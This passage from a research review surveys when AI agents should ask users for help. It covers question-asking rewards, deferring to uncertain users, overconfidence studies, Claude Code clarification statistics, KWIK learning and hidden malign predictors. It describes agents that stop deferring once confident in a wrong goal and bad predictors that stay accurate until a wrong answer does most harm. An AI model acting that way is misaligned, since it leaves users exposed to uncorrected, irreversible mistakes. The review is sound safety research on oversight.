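However, the reward gives the model no reason to stop before the fifth question. One question that drew out everything would earn 1, while five narrow ones would earn 5. Huang and colleagues' formula, as written, would also give 1 for a question about a sentence the user has already revealed. A model trained this way could take up far more of a real user's time than its answers are worth. Rewarding the final result and subtracting a penalty for each question avoids both problems. With a penalty of 0.1 per question, the office assistant would ask which Sam but not why.

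### Deferring to an uncertain user's judgement

An agent that is unsure of its user's goal can also propose an action and let the user approve or block it. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues build on assistance games, a 2016 framework in which the agent and the user share a reward but only the user knows what it is. In such a game, deferring to the user helps the agent achieve its own goal.

Suppose an agent could delete a folder of old backups. There is a 70% chance that the user wants this, for a reward of 1, and a 30% chance that the user still needs the backups, for a reward of −2. Deleting the folder without asking has an expected reward of 0.1, and leaving it alone has a reward of 0. If the agent defers to the user, and the user always decides correctly, the agent deletes the folder only when the user wants it to. The expected reward is then 0.7, which is 0.6 more than deleting without asking.

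The user doesn't have to be perfect. If the user makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, deferring is worth

0.7 × (1 − *e*) − 2 × 0.3 × *e* = 0.7 − 1.3*e*,

which is better than acting alone as long as *e* is below 46%.

An agent with a wrong model of the user can lose the gain from deferring. If it is certain that the user wants the folder gone, it expects a reward of 1 from deleting it immediately and at most 1 from deferring, so even a tiny penalty for asking makes it go ahead, though its true expected reward is still 0.1. An agent that thinks the user errs 50% of the time, when the true rate is 0%, expects 0.05 from deferring and also goes ahead. If the user approves every request without reading it, the agent may expect 0.7 from deferring, but its true expected reward is 0.1 minus the penalty for asking.

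An agent of this kind defers only while it is uncertain. That is reasonable if it has learned what the user wants, but an agent that has become confident in the wrong goal has just as little reason to defer.

### Whether agents can predict their own success

In a long task, an early question can save more work than a late one. If there is a 30% chance that the agent has misunderstood a four-hour task, a question at the start saves an average of 1.2 hours of wasted work, while a question halfway through saves only 0.6 hours. To ask early, the agent has to recognise early that it may fail.

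In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked 2025 models to estimate their chance of success on each of 1,140 short programming tasks before attempting any of them. Every model overestimated its chance of success, but most did better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve.

In a second experiment, the models received nine contracts in a row, each paying $1 for a working program and costing $1 for a failure. The researchers chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them. A model that accepted every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while one that accepted only the tasks it could solve would earn $0.50 per contract offered. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many contracts as before and made almost no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 had cut its acceptance rate to about half by the fifth contract and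 made more money, although it got no better at telling which tasks it could solve.

Barkan and colleagues found that the models' decisions were roughly rational given the probabilities they stated. The losses came from overconfidence, so a better decision rule would not have prevented them.

The third experiment used 500 longer software repairs, with up to 70 actions each. The models estimated their chance of success after every action. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, although Barkan and colleagues had expected the estimates to improve. Only four of the ten models distinguished successes from failures significantly better at the end than after the first action, and reasoning models did no better than the others.

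*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) reports a similar problem. After finishing its work, a Gemini model predicted a success rate of 77%, but the true rate was 22%. In the contract experiment, such an agent would expect to earn $0.54 per task but would lose $0.56 on average. Prompting agents to look for faults in their work reduced the overconfidence but did not eliminate it.

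*Last Step Matters* (2026) tracked three families of uncertainty measures over long research tasks and concluded that early uncertainty can't predict failure. Agents often abandoned one line of search for another, so doubt about an early step may have had little to do with the final answer.

### How often deployed agents stop to ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports on a sample of 500,000 real sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. On complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it.

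Anthropic takes this as a sign that the agent has some awareness of its own uncertainty, but cautions that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. The figures don't show whether the questions improved the results, and complex tasks contain more decisions to ask about. Claude itself classified the sessions, attributing 35% of the agent's stops to offering a choice between approaches, 13% to clarifying a vague request and 11% to seeking approval for an action.

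Users also change how they supervise the agent as they gain experience. New users let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% among users with around 750 sessions. Experienced users interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to rely more on correcting the agent than on approving each step, which is sensible when mistakes are easy to undo.

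A builder can't base this choice on the agent's stated confidence while that confidence is so inflated. The builder can recalibrate it against the agent's past results, or require approval for every irreversible action, however confident the agent is. Requiring approval need not interrupt users often. In a separate sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8% appeared irreversible.

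## When a learner can be guaranteed to ask before it errs

A perfectly calibrated agent that is 99% sure of every action will still be wrong about once in 100 actions, and that mistake may be irreversible. Conformal coverage also holds only on average. A stronger guarantee would be that the learner never gives a wrong answer, because it asks first whenever it could be wrong. A learner could meet this guarantee by asking about everything, so the guarantee is useful only if the number of questions is also limited.

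### Knows What It Knows

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines KWIK learning, which limits both wrong answers and requests for labels. Inputs arrive one at a time, and for each one the learner either answers or outputs "don't know". It receives the label only after a "don't know". A run fails if any answer is wrong or, for numerical answers, more than ε from the truth. The probability of a failed run must be at most δ, and the number of "don't know"s must stay below a fixed bound however long the run lasts.

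If the set of hypotheses *H* is finite and the labels contain no noise, a simple method meets this definition. The learner answers only when every hypothesis in the version space gives the same answer. Otherwise, it outputs "don't know", receives the label and discards every hypothesis that the label contradicts.

Suppose the true hypothesis is in *H*. No label ever contradicts it, so it always survives, and any unanimous answer must be correct. Each "don't know" follows a disagreement, so at least one surviving hypothesis is wrong about that input and the learner discards it. The learner starts with |*H*| hypotheses and never discards the true one, so it outputs "don't know" at most |*H*| − 1 times.

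This example applies the method to three hypotheses about the tank images. The third classifies a tank as Soviet only if it has a Soviet shape and the picture is bright.

| Photograph | Brightness rule | Shape rule | Shape and brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet tank, sunshine | Soviet | Soviet | Soviet |
| American tank, cloud | American | American | American |
| American tank, sunshine | Soviet | American | American |
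| Soviet tank, cloud | American | Soviet | American |

All three rules fit the army's original photographs, which are of the first two kinds, so the learner answers correctly whenever it sees another of these. It outputs "don't know" for the first American tank in sunshine. That picture's label rules out the brightness rule, and the learner can then answer for every later picture of that kind. The first Soviet tank under cloud produces a second "don't know", the maximum for three hypotheses, and its label leaves only the shape rule. If the Soviet tank under cloud had come first, its label would have ruled out both wrong rules at once.

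The proof assumes nothing about the order of the inputs, so it holds even if an adversary chooses them, whereas the label bounds for disagreement-based active learning needed independent draws from one distribution. Taylor and colleagues point out that a deployed system's success can break that assumption, for example if the Soviets learn of the classifier and start disguising their tanks. Under KWIK, the learner never knows when it has asked its last question, because an adversary could hold back the revealing photograph for ten years, but it would still ask when the photograph came.

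Li and colleagues give an example in which the bound is far below the number of possible inputs. One of a bar's ten regulars starts a fight whenever he is there, unless a certain other regular is also there to keep the peace. The owner doesn't know who these two are, and wants to predict from the list of people present whether there will be a fight. There are 1,024 possible groups but only 90 ways to assign the two roles, so the owner has to say "don't know" at most 89 times.

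The set of hypotheses can be infinite. If the answer is a weighted sum of *d* input numbers with unknown weights, *d* noise-free labels are enough. Suppose the learner has seen that the input (1, 1, 1) gives 3 and (1, 0, 0) gives 1. It can deduce by subtraction that (0, 1, 1) gives 2, without knowing every weight. It can't deduce the answer for (0, 0, 1), so it asks. Ordinary regression could settle on weights of 1, 1 and 1, which fit both labels, and would answer 1. In Li and colleagues' example the right answer is 0, and an agent using the fitted weights would take a suboptimal route forever.

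### The price of never being wrong

A learner that must never err can need far more labels than one that is allowed a few mistakes. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) gives the example of searching for a single positive point among the 2ⁿ combinations of *n* yes-or-no features. A learner that always guesses "negative" makes one mistake, which reveals the positive point. A KWIK learner may have to output "don't know" 2ⁿ − 1 times, or 1,048,575 times for 20 features.

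*Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) treats KWIK as the special case in which a mistake carries an infinite penalty and a "don't know" carries a finite one. Few real mistakes warrant an infinite penalty, and allowing even one mistake can greatly reduce the number of questions. *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (2016) describes earlier work that lets the learner make up to *k* mistakes.

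Suppose there are a million hypotheses and two possible labels, and the learner may make one mistake. If fewer than 1,000 surviving hypotheses disagree with the majority, it answers with the majority. If 1,000 or more disagree, it asks, and the label rules out at least 1,000 hypotheses. If an answer is wrong, fewer than 1,000 hypotheses remain, and the learner follows the strict rule from then on. It asks at most about 2,000 questions, compared with 999,999 under the strict rule. However, this works only if the learner finds out when it has made its mistake, and KWIK gives no feedback after an answer.

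Noise also raises the number of questions. To estimate the probability that a biased coin lands heads, the learner needs

(1/(2ε²)) ln(2/δ)

tosses, or 738 for an estimate within 0.05 with 95% confidence. Without noise, it would need one label. For weighted sums, the bound that Li and colleagues report rises from *d* to about *d*³/ε⁴. With ten features and an ε of 0.1, that is 10 million instead of ten, ignoring constants and logarithms. Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013), in *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors*, showed that ordinary Bayesian prediction can also serve as a KWIK learner and matches the best bounds known at the time.

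### When the true hypothesis is missing

The guarantee against errors holds only if the learner's set of hypotheses includes the true one. A learner with only rules about brightness would misclassify every American tank in sunshine without asking, and since it gets labels only when it asks, it would never receive one that showed the error.

When the true hypothesis is missing, the learner detects this only if a label contradicts every surviving hypothesis. This can happen only after the hypotheses have disagreed, so the learner cannot detect an error they all share. The limit on questions still holds, so the learner stops asking even though it continues to give wrong answers.

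Li and colleagues left this case as an open problem. In *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, Szita and Szepesvári (2011) studied a version in which the best hypothesis may be slightly wrong, and found that learning could be substantially slower even on simple problems. According to Taylor and colleagues, the number of labels can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, even for linear hypotheses. *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (2021) adds that the learner must know in advance a limit on how far the best hypothesis is from the truth.

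Slight errors can undermine deduction. For example, two exact points determine a straight line, so a learner that has labels at 1 and 2 can deduce the label at 10. The deduced value is nine times the second label minus eight times the first. If the truth may deviate from the line by 0.1 at each point, the two deviations can add up to an error of 1.7 at 10, so the learner has to ask again.

*Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* also drops the requirement that the learner eventually stop abstaining, since a learner that keeps declining to classify unreadable photographs is behaving correctly. It therefore compares the learner with the best rule that is also allowed to abstain.

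### Later guarantees for costly errors

Several later results replace the guarantee of no errors with a limit on the added risk of catastrophe. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) consider an agent that can ask a mentor what to do in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. They multiply the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step rather than averaging them, because small risks accumulate. An agent that is 99.9% safe at every step has only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe for 1,000 steps.

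"Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help" proves that if the mentor's policy could be anything, an agent either keeps asking at a constant rate or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even with a mentor who never would. The agent's added risk of catastrophe over the whole run and its rate of asking can both approach zero as the run gets longer if two conditions hold. The mentor's policy must belong to a known class that an ordinary online learner could learn, and what the mentor did in one situation must be nearly as safe in a similar one.

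This second requirement depends on how the agent measures similarity, which was also the weak point of distance-aware networks. Plaut and colleagues assume only that some suitable description of the situation exists. The agent doesn't have to know which description that is, but a builder can't easily check that one exists.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that must also earn rewards, in environments with infinitely many states and no resets. Without help, the task is impossible because the agent can't tell which of two untried actions leads to lasting high reward and which to lasting low reward. With a mentor, the agent's average shortfall per step goes to zero, but very slowly. It is of order *T*^(−1/(2*n* + 2)) after *T* steps in *n* dimensions, so halving it takes 16 times as many steps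 in one dimension and about 4 million times as many in ten.

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) makes no assumption about similarity. Its learner imitates a human demonstrator and keeps a probability for each hypothesis about how the demonstrator acts. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of its leading hypotheses assigns to that action, and asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability. If one leading hypothesis gives left and right probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and the only other gives 0.5 each, the learner goes left with probability 0.5, goes right with probability 0.3 and asks with probability 0.2.

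Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of asking falls towards zero and that events very unlikely under the demonstrator remain unlikely under the imitator. Their toy example has roughly half a million hypotheses about how a travel agent picks restaurants for fussy clients. Over 20 runs, the imitator asked an average of about 487 times, or for about 4% of recommendations, and no client left. But the true hypothesis must again be in the set, and the learner has to track the probability of every hypothesis.

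These results are hard to apply to neural networks. In 2016, Taylor and colleagues wrote that efficient KWIK methods were known only for simple classes, such as small finite sets and linear functions of a few variables, and named neural networks as a direction for research. A network with a million 16-bit weights is a finite class, but it has 2^16,000,000 possible settings, so a bound of |*H*| − 1 is too large to be useful. In practice, researchers have used a few networks in place of the full set. Cohen and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Menda and colleagues in which a system became more robust when it handed control to the demonstrator whenever an ensemble of imitators disagreed enough. However, the members of such an ensemble can still all learn the same shortcut.

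### A predictor whose hypotheses are hidden

Taylor and colleagues also consider a system that assigns probabilities directly to the answers to all possible questions, without separate hypotheses to compare. They refer to an open problem that Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, posed about such systems.

Each day, a learner predicts how a particular person would answer 100,000 questions, and has time to get the person's real answer to only one. A day goes well only if all 100,000 predictions are acceptable. There is a good predictor whose predictions always are. The learner's predictor is nearly as good in the sense that its total log loss over any sequence of labelled questions is at most 10 bits higher. The aim is to choose the daily question so that as few days as possible go badly.

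Choosing the question at random could allow 1,000,000 bad days, or about 2,700 years of them. On a bad day, the predictor's expected loss over all the questions is at least 1 bit higher than the good predictor's, since any smaller gap would make its answers acceptable. A random question reveals on average a 100,000th of that gap, and the labels can reveal only 10 bits in total, so the limit is 10 × 100,000 bad days.

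If the learner can see the hypotheses, the figure falls to about 1,000. With 1,024 equally weighted hypotheses, one of them good, their average always gives the true answer at least 1/1,024 of the probability that the good hypothesis gives it, so the average can fall behind the good hypothesis by at most log₂(1,024) = 10 bits. Each day, the learner asks the question on which the hypotheses disagree most. If each hypothesis gives definite answers, every such label rules out at least one hypothesis, as in KWIK, so at most 1,023 days can go badly. Christiano doubted that any strategy could do better in the worst case, where each hypothesis makes one unusual prediction of its own and a label exposes only one hypothesis.

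A learner without access to the hypotheses can't rely on its predictor's uncertainty to choose the most informative question. Suppose that 1,023 of the hypotheses share the same wrong answer to a question. The predictor gives the right answer a probability of 1/1,024, so its uncertainty is only 0.011 bits, yet asking the question would reveal the whole 10-bit gap. A question that the person would answer by tossing a coin has an uncertainty of 1 bit, but asking it reveals nothing. A question's value depends on the difference between the two predictors, and the learner has only one of them. Christiano also considered having the predictor generate questions that it would answer badly, but this has the same problem, since "badly" means worse than the good predictor.

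In a harder version, people break large questions into smaller ones, and a single bad answer to a small question can make the answers to larger ones wrong. Someone counting the prime numbers of 100 binary digits might ask how many begin with 10, then how many begin with 101, and so on. There are more than 2^100 such questions, so random checks are very unlikely to find a bad answer. If two predictors can be compared, the learner can find where they disagree by starting at the top question, checking which of its parts they answer differently, and following that part down. This takes about 100 steps, but it again requires separate predictors.

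### Mixtures of good and bad predictors

Suppose the learner has several predictors and knows that one is good. The others may be arbitrarily bad, and some may be accurate until a wrong answer would do the most harm. Searching for the question on which the predictors disagree most lets the bad ones influence what the person is asked. A bad predictor could disagree with the rest on a strange question that does damage when a person has to answer it. *Reliable prediction* describes a milder form of the problem, in which active learning asks "weird" questions rather than informative ones, and mentions drawing the questions from a realistic model as a partial remedy.

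One proposed refinement uses only questions that come up anyway, as KWIK does. For each question, the system compares the predictors that have scored well so far. If they agree, it gives their shared answer. If they differ significantly, it passes the question to the person, uses the person's answer and updates the scores. A bad predictor can then affect the system only when a suitable question comes up. By disagreeing with the others, it can still cause an interruption at a bad moment, such as when a car has to swerve. To reduce this risk, the system would predict which questions are likely to come up and ask some of them early. The search for likely questions would have to be too weak to find the harmful questions that the refinement was meant to exclude.

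The number of questions remains a problem. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, an online discussion of Cohen and colleagues' work, includes a case with *N* hypotheses and *N* decisions. On each decision, either all the bad hypotheses recommend the same disastrous action or all but one of them recommend the right action. The learner can't distinguish these situations, so it has to ask every time. The number of questions equals one divided by the initial probability of the true hypothesis. For a detailed model of a person, that probability could be astronomically small, making the number of questions astronomically large.

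One reply in that discussion sketches a way to ask fewer questions. Suppose that the true hypothesis has an initial probability of at least δ, and that the malign hypotheses together have at most ε. When there are two possible answers, the learner adds up the initial probabilities of the surviving hypotheses that predict each one. It gives the leading answer if the lead is more than ε or if all the surviving hypotheses agree, and otherwise it asks. A lead of more than ε can't be due to the malign hypotheses alone. While much probability remains, each question removes about half of it, and after that each question removes at least one hypothesis. The learner asks roughly log₂(1/ε) + ε/δ questions in total.

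If ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.001, this comes to about 17 questions, compared with up to 999 if the learner required unanimity. The learner asks fewer questions because it accepts ordinary errors, on the assumption that the other hypotheses are safe even when they are wrong. The discussion also includes two objections. The first is that ε/δ might be 2^100 or more. The second is that efficient learning methods probably run a single hypothesis most of the time, as a trained network does, so there may be no set of hypotheses to sum over.

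### Telling important ambiguities from trivial ones

A larger set of hypotheses is more likely to include the truth, but it can also make the learner ask about irrelevant details. A set rich enough to include the right rule about tanks will also include "go by the shape, unless there is a bird in the top left corner". If none of the army's photographs had a bird there, this rule fits them all, and the learner will answer "don't know" to the first picture that has one. If the set contains every possible rule, the surviving rules will give conflicting answers for every kind of photograph the learner hasn't seen. With 30 yes-or-no features, it could ask more than a billion questions, nearly all of them pointless.

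The learner therefore has to judge which disagreements to ask a person about, and one way is to consider how plausible the competing hypotheses are. If a wrong answer is 1,000 times as bad as a question, the learner should ask when the hypotheses that dispute its answer have a combined probability above 0.1%. The bird rule's probability could be well below that. But this gives up the original guarantee, because safety now depends on how accurate the learner's probabilities are. If the learner favored brightness as an explanation so strongly that it gave the shape rule a probability of 0.01%, it would call the American tank Soviet without asking. Taylor and colleagues say more work is needed to understand when Bayesian classifiers will identify the important ambiguities.

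The other test is how bad a mistake would be, as in value-of-information calculations. But the learner can't work that out from the pictures, and if it is learning what its user wants, how bad a mistake would be is part of what it still has to learn. Someone has to supply some of that judgement beforehand, for instance by listing the decisions that always go to a person.
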